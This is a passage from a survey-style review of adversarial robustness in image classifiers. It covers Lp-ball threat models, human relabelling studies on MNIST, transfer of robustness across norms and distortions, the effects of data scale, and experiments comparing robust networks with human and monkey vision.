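Jacobsen and colleagues also wrote a program that finds such changes. For a given test digit, it searches slightly rotated, shifted or resized training digits of other classes for a close match. It then moves the test digit's pixels towards the match as far as the budget allows. The program doesn't use the classifier being tested, so the same altered digits can test any network.

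A year later, the same five researchers extended the work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). They used this program and also had one researcher alter digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a label other than the original.

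| L-infinity budget | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

On 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, all raters gave the same label, so ambiguous handwriting does not explain these results.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a digit classifier that other researchers had published in 2019 with a proof of 87% certified accuracy at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this budget, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human raters only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, the classifier agreed with the raters 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but on many of these digits the label it guarantees had become wrong. The 12% is an extreme case, because a researcher drew those digits to look like other numbers, and most changes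 within the budget would not make one digit look like another.

When people relabelled digits that had been altered at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at the same budget never did. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the training budget rose. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended one. Undefended networks are far easier to fool with ordinary attacks, however.

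Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because MNIST's digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, with no faint grey strokes. A network can also do well on such clean data by relying on patterns that have little to do with a digit's shape. For example, Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and that a change of 0.4 barely affects it. Rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training made the networks agree with people more often, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

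### The choice of radius

Tramèr and colleagues write $\varepsilon^*(x)$ for the size of the smallest change to a photograph $x$ that would make people label it differently. If the budget is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a classifier can pass the test and still fail on larger changes that people consider harmless. If the budget is larger, passing the test requires the classifier to keep the old label on an image that people would label differently.

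No L2 radius on ImageNet includes all the images people would call the same while excluding those they would call different. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an L2 change of 19, while brightening a photograph by 0.1 takes about 39. A ball that includes the brighter photograph also includes the pineapple. In an example from Jacobsen and colleagues, a change that replaces a tennis ball with a strawberry has an L2 norm of 23.2, smaller than the 24.3 of nearly invisible noise.

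The right radius also varies between images. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so one radius for the whole test set will be too large for some images and too small for others. Sharif and colleagues consider a separate threshold for each image, but doing this for a large test set would require an automatic method, which they do not have.

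Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect replacement for Lp distance, one that always puts images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every image, because the nearest example would always have the right label.

An imperfect distance could still improve on an Lp norm, and distances learned by neural networks are meant to do so. Simple similarity formulas such as SSIM can fail in the same way as the norms. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it. Goodfellow (2018) shows in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that under the L0, L1 and L2 norms, some digits of different classes are closer together than a digit and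 its noisy copy. One 7 and one 9 are only 3.21 apart in L2. Their L-infinity distance is 0.996, almost the maximum, which is one reason to prefer that norm for digits.

None of these studies tested whether people would change their labels for ImageNet images perturbed within 4/255. The experiments on excessive invariance used digits and budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, 19 and 25 times as large. Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet evidence consists of individual pictures. The L2 change that produces the pineapple is three times the largest L2 change that 4/255 allows, and the best L-infinity example they cite, a cat that takes on the look of a shower curtain, needed 16/255. The nearest evidence at a standard budget is from CIFAR-10, where Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks at 8/255 had made some images invalid.

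Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the trade-off was not yet apparent on ImageNet because nobody could train a classifier robust enough to show it. AdvXL has since reached 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, so researchers could now run the same kind of human test on it. Until they do, there is better evidence that ImageNet's balls are too small than that they are too large. They exclude a slightly brighter version of the same photograph, and there is little evidence that they include many photographs with a different correct label.

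### What attackers do

An attacker may have no reason to keep a change small. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, gives the example of an altered traffic sign. An attacker might hide the alteration so that nobody notices and reports it, but in many systems nobody is watching, such as a service that verifies millions of faces so that people don't have to check each one. Borji therefore wants to count any change, visible or not, that makes the model err while the correct label stays the same.

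Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask researchers who study an attack for security reasons to describe at least one realistic situation in which someone would use it. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), which defends work on Lp robustness, cites them among the critics of norm-bounded attackers. It summarises the criticism that this threat model is too weak, because it limits attackers in ways that real ones are not limited, and also too strong, because it lets them set every pixel exactly, which requires complete control of the input. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can change one small area far more than the ball allows, but has much less freedom elsewhere.

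There is little evidence about real attackers, and most of it comes from computer security. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, from industry and universities, summed up their view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". They could not identify anyone who had used gradients to build a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites them for the same point about network intrusion detection systems, and adds that attackers usually cannot see the model or query it freely. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also finds that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

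These findings may not hold for image classifiers. Many image systems use public encoders such as CLIP, so an attacker can download a copy and compute gradients on it. The resulting adversarial examples often fool other networks too. Victims may also fail to detect such attacks or decide not to report them. Still, if attackers mostly use simple methods, robust accuracy measured against a white-box attacker is a poor predictor of how often a system will fail in practice.

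### The Lp ball as a minimum test

Defenders of Lp norms mostly accept these criticisms. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, describes the norm-bounded threat model as highly limited and a poor match for real threats. It recommends the model anyway because its clear definition helps researchers make principled progress towards strong defences. It also argues that a classifier that fails against Lp-bounded changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. On this view, robustness within the ball is a minimum requirement and does not establish that a classifier is safe.

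*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* argues that a proof can use an Lp ball because the ball has an exact definition, whereas nobody can formally define "means the same to a person". It also argues that other kinds of robustness build on Lp robustness, and that training for Lp robustness gives a network other useful properties.

Whether robustness in an Lp ball is a minimum test for a classifier depends on the ball's radius. If every image in the ball still deserves the original label, any robust classifier should pass, and a failure is a real error. At a radius of 0.4 on MNIST, some images in the ball no longer deserve the original label, so a classifier that agreed with people would fail the test on some digits. At 4/255 on ImageNet, it is plausible that the label holds throughout the ball for most photographs, though the evidence is mostly the absence of known counterexamples.

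Whether a classifier that fails the test is insecure also depends on the attacker. Someone who uploads an image file can set every pixel, so a classifier that fails inside the ball is vulnerable to that attacker. Someone who can only change the scene in front of a camera may be unable to produce the failing image, so a test with stickers, lighting or viewing angles would be more informative in that case.

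## Does robustness inside the ball carry over to other changes?

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist one kind of change, usually an L-infinity change of up to 4/255. Attackers can use other kinds, and weather or a cheap camera can alter photographs in ways the training did not cover. Adversarially trained ImageNet networks are more robust than ordinary ones to changes measured in other norms and to some visible distortions, but they can do worse on images with fog or lower contrast.

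### Other norms

The largest L2 ball that fits inside the L-infinity ball of radius 4/255 also has radius 4/255 (about 0.016), because a longer L2 change could fall entirely on one colour value and exceed the limit. The usual ImageNet test budgets for the other norms are much larger, 2 for L2 and 75 for L1. An L2 budget of 2 lets an attacker change 650 colour values by 20 brightness steps each, and an L1 budget of 75 lets an attacker turn 25 black pixels white. Training only against L-infinity changes does not expose a network to changes this concentrated, so any robustness to them is a by-product.

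Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, measured how well robustness carries over to other changes for many network designs. Wang and colleagues did the same for AdvXL. All the networks in the table were trained only against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, and all scores under attack come from AutoAttack.

| Network | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
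|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.9% | 33.2% | 18.9% | 3.8% |
| ViT-S | 66.6% | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem, 224-pixel images | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same ConvNeXt-L, 320-pixel images | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

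AdvXL beat the best earlier L-infinity-trained network by 14.2 points in accuracy under L2 attacks and 12.9 points under L1 attacks. It is almost as accurate under L2 attacks as under L-infinity attacks. Under L1 attacks, however, it misclassifies nearly half of the images that it labels correctly without an attack.

Some of the progress in the last two columns comes from image size. The ConvNeXt-L gained 9.2 points in L2 and 11.6 in L1 when tested on larger images, with no change to its weights. A fixed L2 or L1 budget is less demanding on a larger image because the same visible change has a larger norm. Singh and colleagues found that larger images bring only a marginal gain if the L2 budget grows in proportion to the image's width. AdvXL probably has the same advantage, since its final training stage used 336-pixel images, but the network it beat had that advantage too.

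A network's L-infinity score doesn't reliably predict its L2 and L1 scores. The ResNet-50 and the ViT-S are about three points apart in L-infinity, but the ViT-S has more than twice the L2 score and nearly six times the L1 score. Singh and colleagues traced part of such differences to the stem, the first few layers of a network. The standard stem of a ConvNeXt or vision transformer converts each square patch into numbers in one step, while a convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually, through several layers that look at small overlapping areas. In a basic training run, switching to a convolutional stem raised a ConvNeXt-T's L-infinity score by only half a point, from 37.1% to 37.6%, but raised its L2 score from 28.9% to 40.2% and its L1 score from 8.8% to 18.6%. InternImage, which normally has a convolutional stem, kept its L-infinity robustness with a patch stem but lost robustness in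 the other norms. Singh and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

Other design choices improve robustness in one norm and reduce it in another. When Singh and colleagues added heavy augmentation (strong random edits to the training images) to the plain ConvNeXt-T, its L-infinity score rose from 41.6% to 46.5%, but its L2 score fell from 42.4% to 38.1% and its L1 score from 18.9% to 14.9%. The same augmentation raised all three scores when the network had a convolutional stem. A developer who tunes a network only on the L-infinity leaderboard could therefore make it less robust in L2 and L1 without noticing.

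### Training against several norms at once

The obvious remedy is to train the network against attacks in several norms. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied the trade-offs this creates, in theory and in experiments, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. As Singh and colleagues summarise it, a network trained this way is less robust in each norm than a network trained for that norm alone.

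The example of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, also shows why robustness in two norms can conflict. Their L-infinity attacker defeats a classifier that relies on the weak features but not one that relies on the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 defeats only the second classifier, because that budget is exactly enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but spreading it over the 10,000 weak features shifts their average by only 0.0002.

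Each attack alone has a defence with 95% accuracy or better, but no classifier does well when the attacker can choose either method. A +1 example with its weak features pushed down looks just like a −1 example with its strong feature flipped, so the classifier has to give both the same answer. It can therefore be right on little more than half of the attacked examples, which is about what guessing achieves.

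Real photographs need not behave like this, and the measured conflicts are milder. Some of the reported robust accuracies may also be too high. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from several random points for some CIFAR-10 networks. Those networks faced an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 7.84. The L1 budget is enough to turn two black pixels white.

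### Rotations and shifts

Slight rotations and shifts take a picture far outside any small Lp ball, as in Sharif and colleagues' examples of a dog and a horse. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that leading classifiers make mistakes on rotated and shifted images. Adding randomly rotated and shifted copies to the training data helped relatively little. Training on the copies the classifier handled worst helped much more, as did classifying several transformed copies of each test image and combining the predictions.

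Searching for the worst rotated and shifted copy of an image differs from a norm-bounded attack because there are only three settings to vary (the angle, the horizontal distance and the vertical distance) rather than 150,528 colour values. With 31 angles and 11 distances in each direction, for instance, there are 3,751 copies, and an attacker can try them all. Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient methods cannot reliably find the worst rotation or shift, although they usually do well in Lp balls. A defence tested only with gradients could therefore look more robust to rotation than it is.

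The trade-off with accuracy may also differ for rotations and shifts, which *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) attributes to their group structure. Any rotation can be undone by another rotation, so all the rotated versions of one picture form a family, and no picture belongs to two families. A classifier can therefore give each family a single label without conflict. Lp balls lack this structure, because an image can lie in the balls around two different photographs. The argument is cleanest for complete rotations. In practice, rotating a photograph cuts off its corners, and some labels depend on orientation, as with a 6 and a 9. The paper's experiments used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so it is uncertain whether the result holds for ImageNet.

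### Distortions that the developer did not expect

ImageNet-UA is a benchmark for attacks that a network has not met in training. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built 19 attacks outside the Lp norms and chose eight for the main score. Each attack applies a distortion $A$ whose settings $\delta$ the attacker can adjust:

$$x'=A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

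The norm limits only the attack's settings, so the pixels may change a great deal. In the snow attack, for example, the settings are the brightness of each snowflake laid over the photograph, and PGD adjusts them until the classifier errs. The other seven attacks warp the picture; lay wood-grain rings, coloured polygons or striped noise over it; shift its colour channels in horizontal bands; pixelate parts of it; or alter the numbers that a JPEG file stores for each small patch. Kaufmann and colleagues checked with human participants that the distorted pictures keep their meaning at the strength used for the main results.

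The score, called unforeseen adversarial accuracy or UA2, is the average accuracy over the set $\mathbf A$ of eight attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f)=\frac{1}{|\mathbf A|}\sum_{A\in\mathbf A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f).$$

The table compares networks trained against norm-bounded perturbations with ordinary ones. The L-infinity scores come from a PGD attack, so they may be somewhat higher than those AutoAttack would give.

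| Network | Training | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | L2, budget 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base | L-infinity, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base | L-infinity, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | Ordinary, with extra data | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
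| DINOv2 ViT-large | Ordinary, with extra data | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Norm training carries over to other changes. It raised the ResNet-50's score on these distortions from 1.6% to 10.0%, or to 13.9% with L2 training, but lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline. DINOv2, which learned from 142 million selected photographs without labels or adversarial training, scored highest. DINOv2 ViT-large has more than three times as many weights as the ViT-base and was trained on far more data, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, its score shows that a network can do well on these distortions with little L-infinity robustness.

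The two kinds of network fail on different distortions:

| Attack | ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity-trained | DINOv2 ViT-large |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 39.0% | 14.3% |
| Snow | 30.2% | 14.2% |
| Wood grain | 47.9% | 39.7% |
| Warping | 23.8% | 42.6% |
| Striped noise | 12.8% | 29.9% |
| Coloured polygons | 2.5% | 46.2% |

The norm-trained network is well ahead on JPEG changes, which are the most similar to the fine pixel patterns it trained against, but it fails on almost every image when the attack adds large coloured shapes. If an attacker can try all eight attacks on an image and keep whichever works, accuracy cannot exceed the lowest of the eight scores, which is 2.5% for the ConvNeXt-base and 14.2% for DINOv2. An average like UA2 does not show this limit.

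An earlier version of the paper, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), tested the effect of larger training budgets on 100 of ImageNet's classes. They scored each network by comparing it, over six attack strengths, with networks trained against the attack being tested. A score of 100 means that it does as well as those networks. The last column averages the scores for six attacks: L1, warping, JPEG, fog, snow and striped noise.

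| L-infinity training budget | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | L2 score | Average of six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

As the L-infinity training budget rises to 4/255, every score except clean accuracy improves. Beyond 8/255, further gains in L-infinity robustness lower the other scores. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is below the point where this decline starts, at least for the ResNet-50 that Kang and colleagues used. Their best L2-trained network reached 50.7 in the last column, and they found that training against more attacks did not easily improve on it.

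Attackers can also edit a photograph with an image generator, changing its lighting or background while keeping the object. Kaufmann and colleagues left such attacks out because they are often hard to bound and can be unstable. Diffusion models edit photographs far better than the 2018 and 2019 generators Kaufmann and colleagues had in mind, but a tester still has to decide how much editing to allow before the picture no longer shows the same object.

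### Noise, fog and new pictures

Most altered photographs were not altered by an attacker. ImageNet-C applies 19 kinds of corruption to the validation images, including noise, blur, weather and digital faults, at five levels of severity. These changes are random or fixed, so classifiers handle them more easily than attacks of the same type. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the distortions they designed had only a moderate effect when the settings were random and a large effect when the settings were optimised.

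Corruptions can still change an image far more than an Lp ball allows. Halving the contrast of a photograph moves every pixel value halfway towards mid-grey, so a brightness of 228 becomes 178. That is a change of 50 steps, while the standard budget allows four.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) uses frequency to explain why adversarial training helps with noise but can hurt with fog or contrast. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies vary slowly across the picture, as in a sky or a shadow, while high frequencies can change from one pixel to the next. Random noise has much of its strength in high frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast mostly affect low frequencies, where photographs have most of their content. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to noise by making it ignore faint, fine patterns. The network then depends more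 on the broad patterns that fog washes out.

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measures this dependence directly by splitting a network's gradient with respect to the image into frequencies. A large component at one frequency means that a small wave of that frequency would change the output a lot. The sensitive frequencies depend on the dataset and architecture as well as the training method, so two adversarially trained networks may be sensitive to different frequencies. Adding a training penalty that shifts the sensitivity to other frequencies improved accuracy on robustness tests.

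Other test sets contain new pictures. ImageNet-V2 is a fresh set of photographs gathered in the same way as the original test set, ObjectNet shows household objects in odd positions and places, and ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. An embroidered fox is not close to any photograph of a fox in pixel distance, so robustness inside a ball does not directly show whether a network will recognize it. ARES-Bench, a 2023 benchmark, also reports a trade-off here. Among networks of the same architecture, those with more adversarial robustness tend to be less robust to natural shifts.

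### More data or better data

Ordinary training on large datasets can rival norm training on distortions, so the amount of data might matter more than the defence. Zimmerli and colleagues examined this in September 2025 with 36 networks, none adversarially trained, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six groups of changes: random shifts in colour and brightness, two families of semi-transparent geometric masks, objects cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of images a network labels correctly at first but gets wrong after a change.

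More training data helped most, by a wide margin, against the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R. It helped only moderately against colour changes and ImageNet-C, and its benefit against masks and new backgrounds fell in between. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that this is because web collections already contain drawings and paintings, while artificial noise and blur are rare in any training set.

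The 3.2-point drop in attack success that they report for each tenfold increase in data is also partly an illusion, because larger datasets usually train larger networks. When they fitted both effects together, the result was

$$\text{attack success rate}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{weights}).$$

By this formula, a thousand times more images at the same network size lowers the success rate by only 1.4 points, while ten times more weights lowers it by 12.5 points. Size and data are correlated among the 36 networks (coefficient 0.59), so the formula can't separate their effects perfectly, but the effect of data alone looks small.

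The choice of training images seems to matter more than their number. DINOv2's largest version had the lowest attack success rate of all (10.3%, where lower is better), and SigLIP networks trained on 155 times as many images came close to that rate but did not beat it. Zimmerli and colleagues also compared the attack success rates of four CLIP networks of the same design, ViT-L/14, trained on different datasets.

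| Training collection | Images | All changes | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C, most severe | Strongest circle mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 400 million | 27.1% | 9.5% | 51.6% | 83.0% |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 2.5 billion | 24.3% | 8.3% | 45.5% | 77.3% |
| DFN, strictly filtered | 2 billion | 24.0% | 9.0% | 41.6% | 87.7% |
| EVA02, two sources combined | 2 billion | 18.5% | 6.3% | 29.6% | 69.8% |

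Training MetaCLIP on six times more data improved its overall score by less than three points. The model trained on the filtered collection did well on colour changes but worst of all under heavy masks, and Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter removed pictures with partly hidden objects. EVA02 did best overall, and they credit its mixture of data sources. The four teams also trained their networks differently, which could have contributed to these results.

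A comparison between two versions of the BEiTv2 network supports the view that extra data helps selectively. One version was also trained on the larger ImageNet-21K before its final training on ImageNet. With this extra training, the attack success rate fell from 61.1% to 23.9% for objects pasted onto cloudy noise and from 77.9% to 49.9% for one dense mask. It did not improve for a slightly different mask (68.7% to 69.0%), and colour changes affected both versions almost equally.

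Zimmerli and colleagues then trained networks on masked images, much as adversarial training uses norm-bounded changes. They trained ordinary ResNet-50 networks for three more passes through ImageNet, with a mask on half of the images. The protection extended to some other masks. In a ten-class test with a denser and much more opaque pattern, a network trained on low-opacity triangles kept 87% accuracy, while the ordinary ResNet-50 fell to 26% and people stayed above 93%. Masks with 5 or 20 sides fooled the retrained networks on fewer than 16% of images, compared with 39% and 47% for the ordinary one, and clean accuracy stayed between 75% and 77%. Most of the protection disappeared when the masks came in colours that were not used in training.

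## Do norm-robust classifiers see images as people do?

If people also ignore the faint patterns that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore, a robust network should label images more as people do, even outside the Lp ball. Experiments on human viewers partly support this, but a 2026 study that directly compared networks' labels with people's found large disagreements.

### Gradients that follow the picture

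Displayed as a picture, the gradient of an ordinary network's loss with respect to the input pixels looks like static. Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2018 that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look meaningful to people, with large values along the outlines of objects.

The mathematics of the attack suggests why. The loss changes by about $g_i\delta_i$ when the value $x_i$ changes by a small amount $\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at that value. The worst L-infinity change moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction, so

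$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i| .$$

If the loss has a gradient of only 0.001 with respect to each of the image's 150,528 values, the gradients sum to about 151, and an attack at 4/255 adds about 2.4 to the loss. This cuts the probability of the correct label from 90% to about 8%. Adversarial training therefore penalises even slight sensitivity to thousands of irrelevant pixels, and the remaining sensitivity tends to be where the picture has strong content.

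In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) based a score on this link. They convert a photograph and the model's gradient for it into maps of their strongest edges, then compute how well the maps match. Across 38 image classifiers and vision-language systems, the score ordered pairs of models the same way as attack-based tests 83.72% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. Scrambling the positions of the gradient values lowered the agreement substantially. Because the score compares gradients with edges in the photograph, not with human judgments, it is only indirect evidence that robust networks work more like people.

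### Changes that alter what people report

If a robust network's gradient points towards something people recognize, following it far enough should change what they report seeing. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with nine animal categories made from ImageNet classes. For each of several ResNet-50 networks, they used PGD to alter photographs, either to make the network stop predicting the original category or to make it predict a particular new one. The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of the nine categories.

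Changes to images designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on how people categorized them. When the network had been adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3, changes of L2 length 30 led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the changes were aimed at a particular category, participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in a real picture of the target category, limited to the same L2 length, did not work. Changes designed with the trained network also succeeded 70% of the time when the starting picture was random noise.

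Changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a second, separately trained network of the guide's type. The gap between people and ordinary networks is much larger.

A budget of 30 is large for robustness research. Spread evenly, it moves every colour value by about 20 brightness steps, and it is almost five times the largest L2 change possible within 4/255. Gaziv and colleagues call it small because random changes of that size don't alter people's answers, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But in Tramèr and colleagues' example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took a change of only 19. Some of the altered pictures may really show the new animal, just as some of the attacked images in Bartoldson and colleagues' human test no longer matched their labels. The experiment therefore shows that robust networks respond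 to features people recognize, but it is weaker evidence that people are fragile.

Guide networks trained with a budget of 1 produced changes that affected people less, as did those trained with a budget of 10 when the aim was to disrupt the original category. Networks trained against L-infinity changes were significantly worse than L2-trained ones at steering people towards a chosen category. Gaziv and colleagues' strongest results may therefore not hold for the classifiers at the top of RobustBench's L-infinity ranking.

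### Neurons in monkey visual cortex

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, compared networks with the brain directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that the brain uses to recognize objects. Each site's response $r_i(x)$ is the number of electrical pulses it produces shortly after picture $x$ appears. Its sensitivity at an L2 budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in response within the budget, averaged over pictures and divided by the site's ordinary variation $\sigma_i$ from picture to picture:

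$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb E_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2<\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\right].$$

Dividing by the response's usual variation puts neurons and artificial units on the same scale. If a site's response usually varies by 10 pulses and the worst small change to the image shifts it by 5, its sensitivity is 0.5.

Researchers can't compute gradients through a brain, so Guo and colleagues fitted a robust network to the recordings, attacked that network, and showed the altered images to the monkey. They then refitted the network to the new responses and repeated the process over six days. At a perturbation budget of 1, the attacks on the last day changed the neurons' responses 2.7 times as much as those on the second day. The neurons' true sensitivity may be higher, because the fitted network is an approximation.

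The neurons were about ten times less sensitive than the units in the last feature layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the units in two networks adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3. At a budget of about 2.5, a picture from a category that normally drew a weak response from a site could draw as strong a response as the site's preferred category. At a budget of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred categories. People could hardly detect the smallest changes. In a separate test, 50 participants judged whether two pictures shown in quick succession were identical, and at a budget of 1 they were right 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

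Guo and colleagues asked how vision can be so stable if its neurons are not. They suggested that vision may be less stable than it seems, or that the brain corrects errors by combining many neurons. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, argue for a version of the second explanation. If the brain represents an object's category across many neurons, an attack on one neuron need not affect what the monkey recognizes. They assume that the altered pictures did not fool the monkey, but Guo and colleagues did not test this.

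A unit's sensitivity measures how much its response changes, not whether it responds to the right things. A unit that never responded to anything would have a sensitivity of zero. Robust networks can therefore match neurons on this measure and still label pictures differently from people.

### Ordinary attacks on people

Attacks on ordinary networks also affect people, but the effects are small. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten networks at once, because changes that fool many networks are more likely to fool another. To some of these networks they added a first layer that blurs the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. They allowed changes of up to 32/255 in L-infinity, eight times the standard budget. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 65 milliseconds, followed by flashes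 of random black and white patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

The researchers included two controls. In the first, they turned the adversarial pattern upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept the amount of distortion the same but broke the match between pattern and picture. The flipped patterns changed the answers of two networks outside the attacked group on fewer than 1.5% of images, and people made more mistakes on the upright patterns than on the flipped ones. In the second control, neither of the labels offered to participants was correct. For example, an airplane might carry a pattern designed to make the networks classify it as a dog, while participants had to choose between "cat" and "dog". Participants chose the label that the attack targeted more often than chance.

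With unlimited time, people generally gave the right label. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's feedback connections, which need time to act, may protect people from the attacks. Alternatively, people may still be vulnerable to some attacks even with unlimited time, but not to those designed for networks without feedback.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. They showed two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. In one experiment, the attack on the networks pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Three such experiments each had nearly 400 participants. Over all budgets, people chose the version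 that the networks scored higher for the class in question a few percentage points more often than chance. They still made few errors when labelling single altered pictures, even at 16/255.

| Experiment | Size of change | Effect on people | Effect on networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, brief viewing | 32/255 | About 4 to 9 points more errors than with the flipped pattern | Attack succeeds on 57% to 89% of images, on networks it was not designed for |
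| Veerabadran and colleagues, unlimited time | 2/255 | Choose the targeted version 52% of the time | An unattacked network chooses it 85.3% of the time |
| Gaziv and colleagues, robust guide | L2 length 30 | About 90% of answers leave the original category | Same disruption at about half the size |

In the second row, chance is 50%, so the effect is 2 points on people and 35 points on the network. Some of the effect in the first row may be unrelated to shared features. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, people's error rate was 13.5% with the aligned pattern and 8.9% with the control. The researchers acknowledge that a change as large as 32/255 may cover up useful parts of the picture.

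Agreement between people and networks also depends on how researchers test it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, concluded that people can reliably anticipate the labels networks give to adversarial images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and varied with the images and possible answers used. People often made educated guesses from features such as colour, and agreement fell to near chance when the experiments controlled for this.

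### Setting robust classifiers against one another

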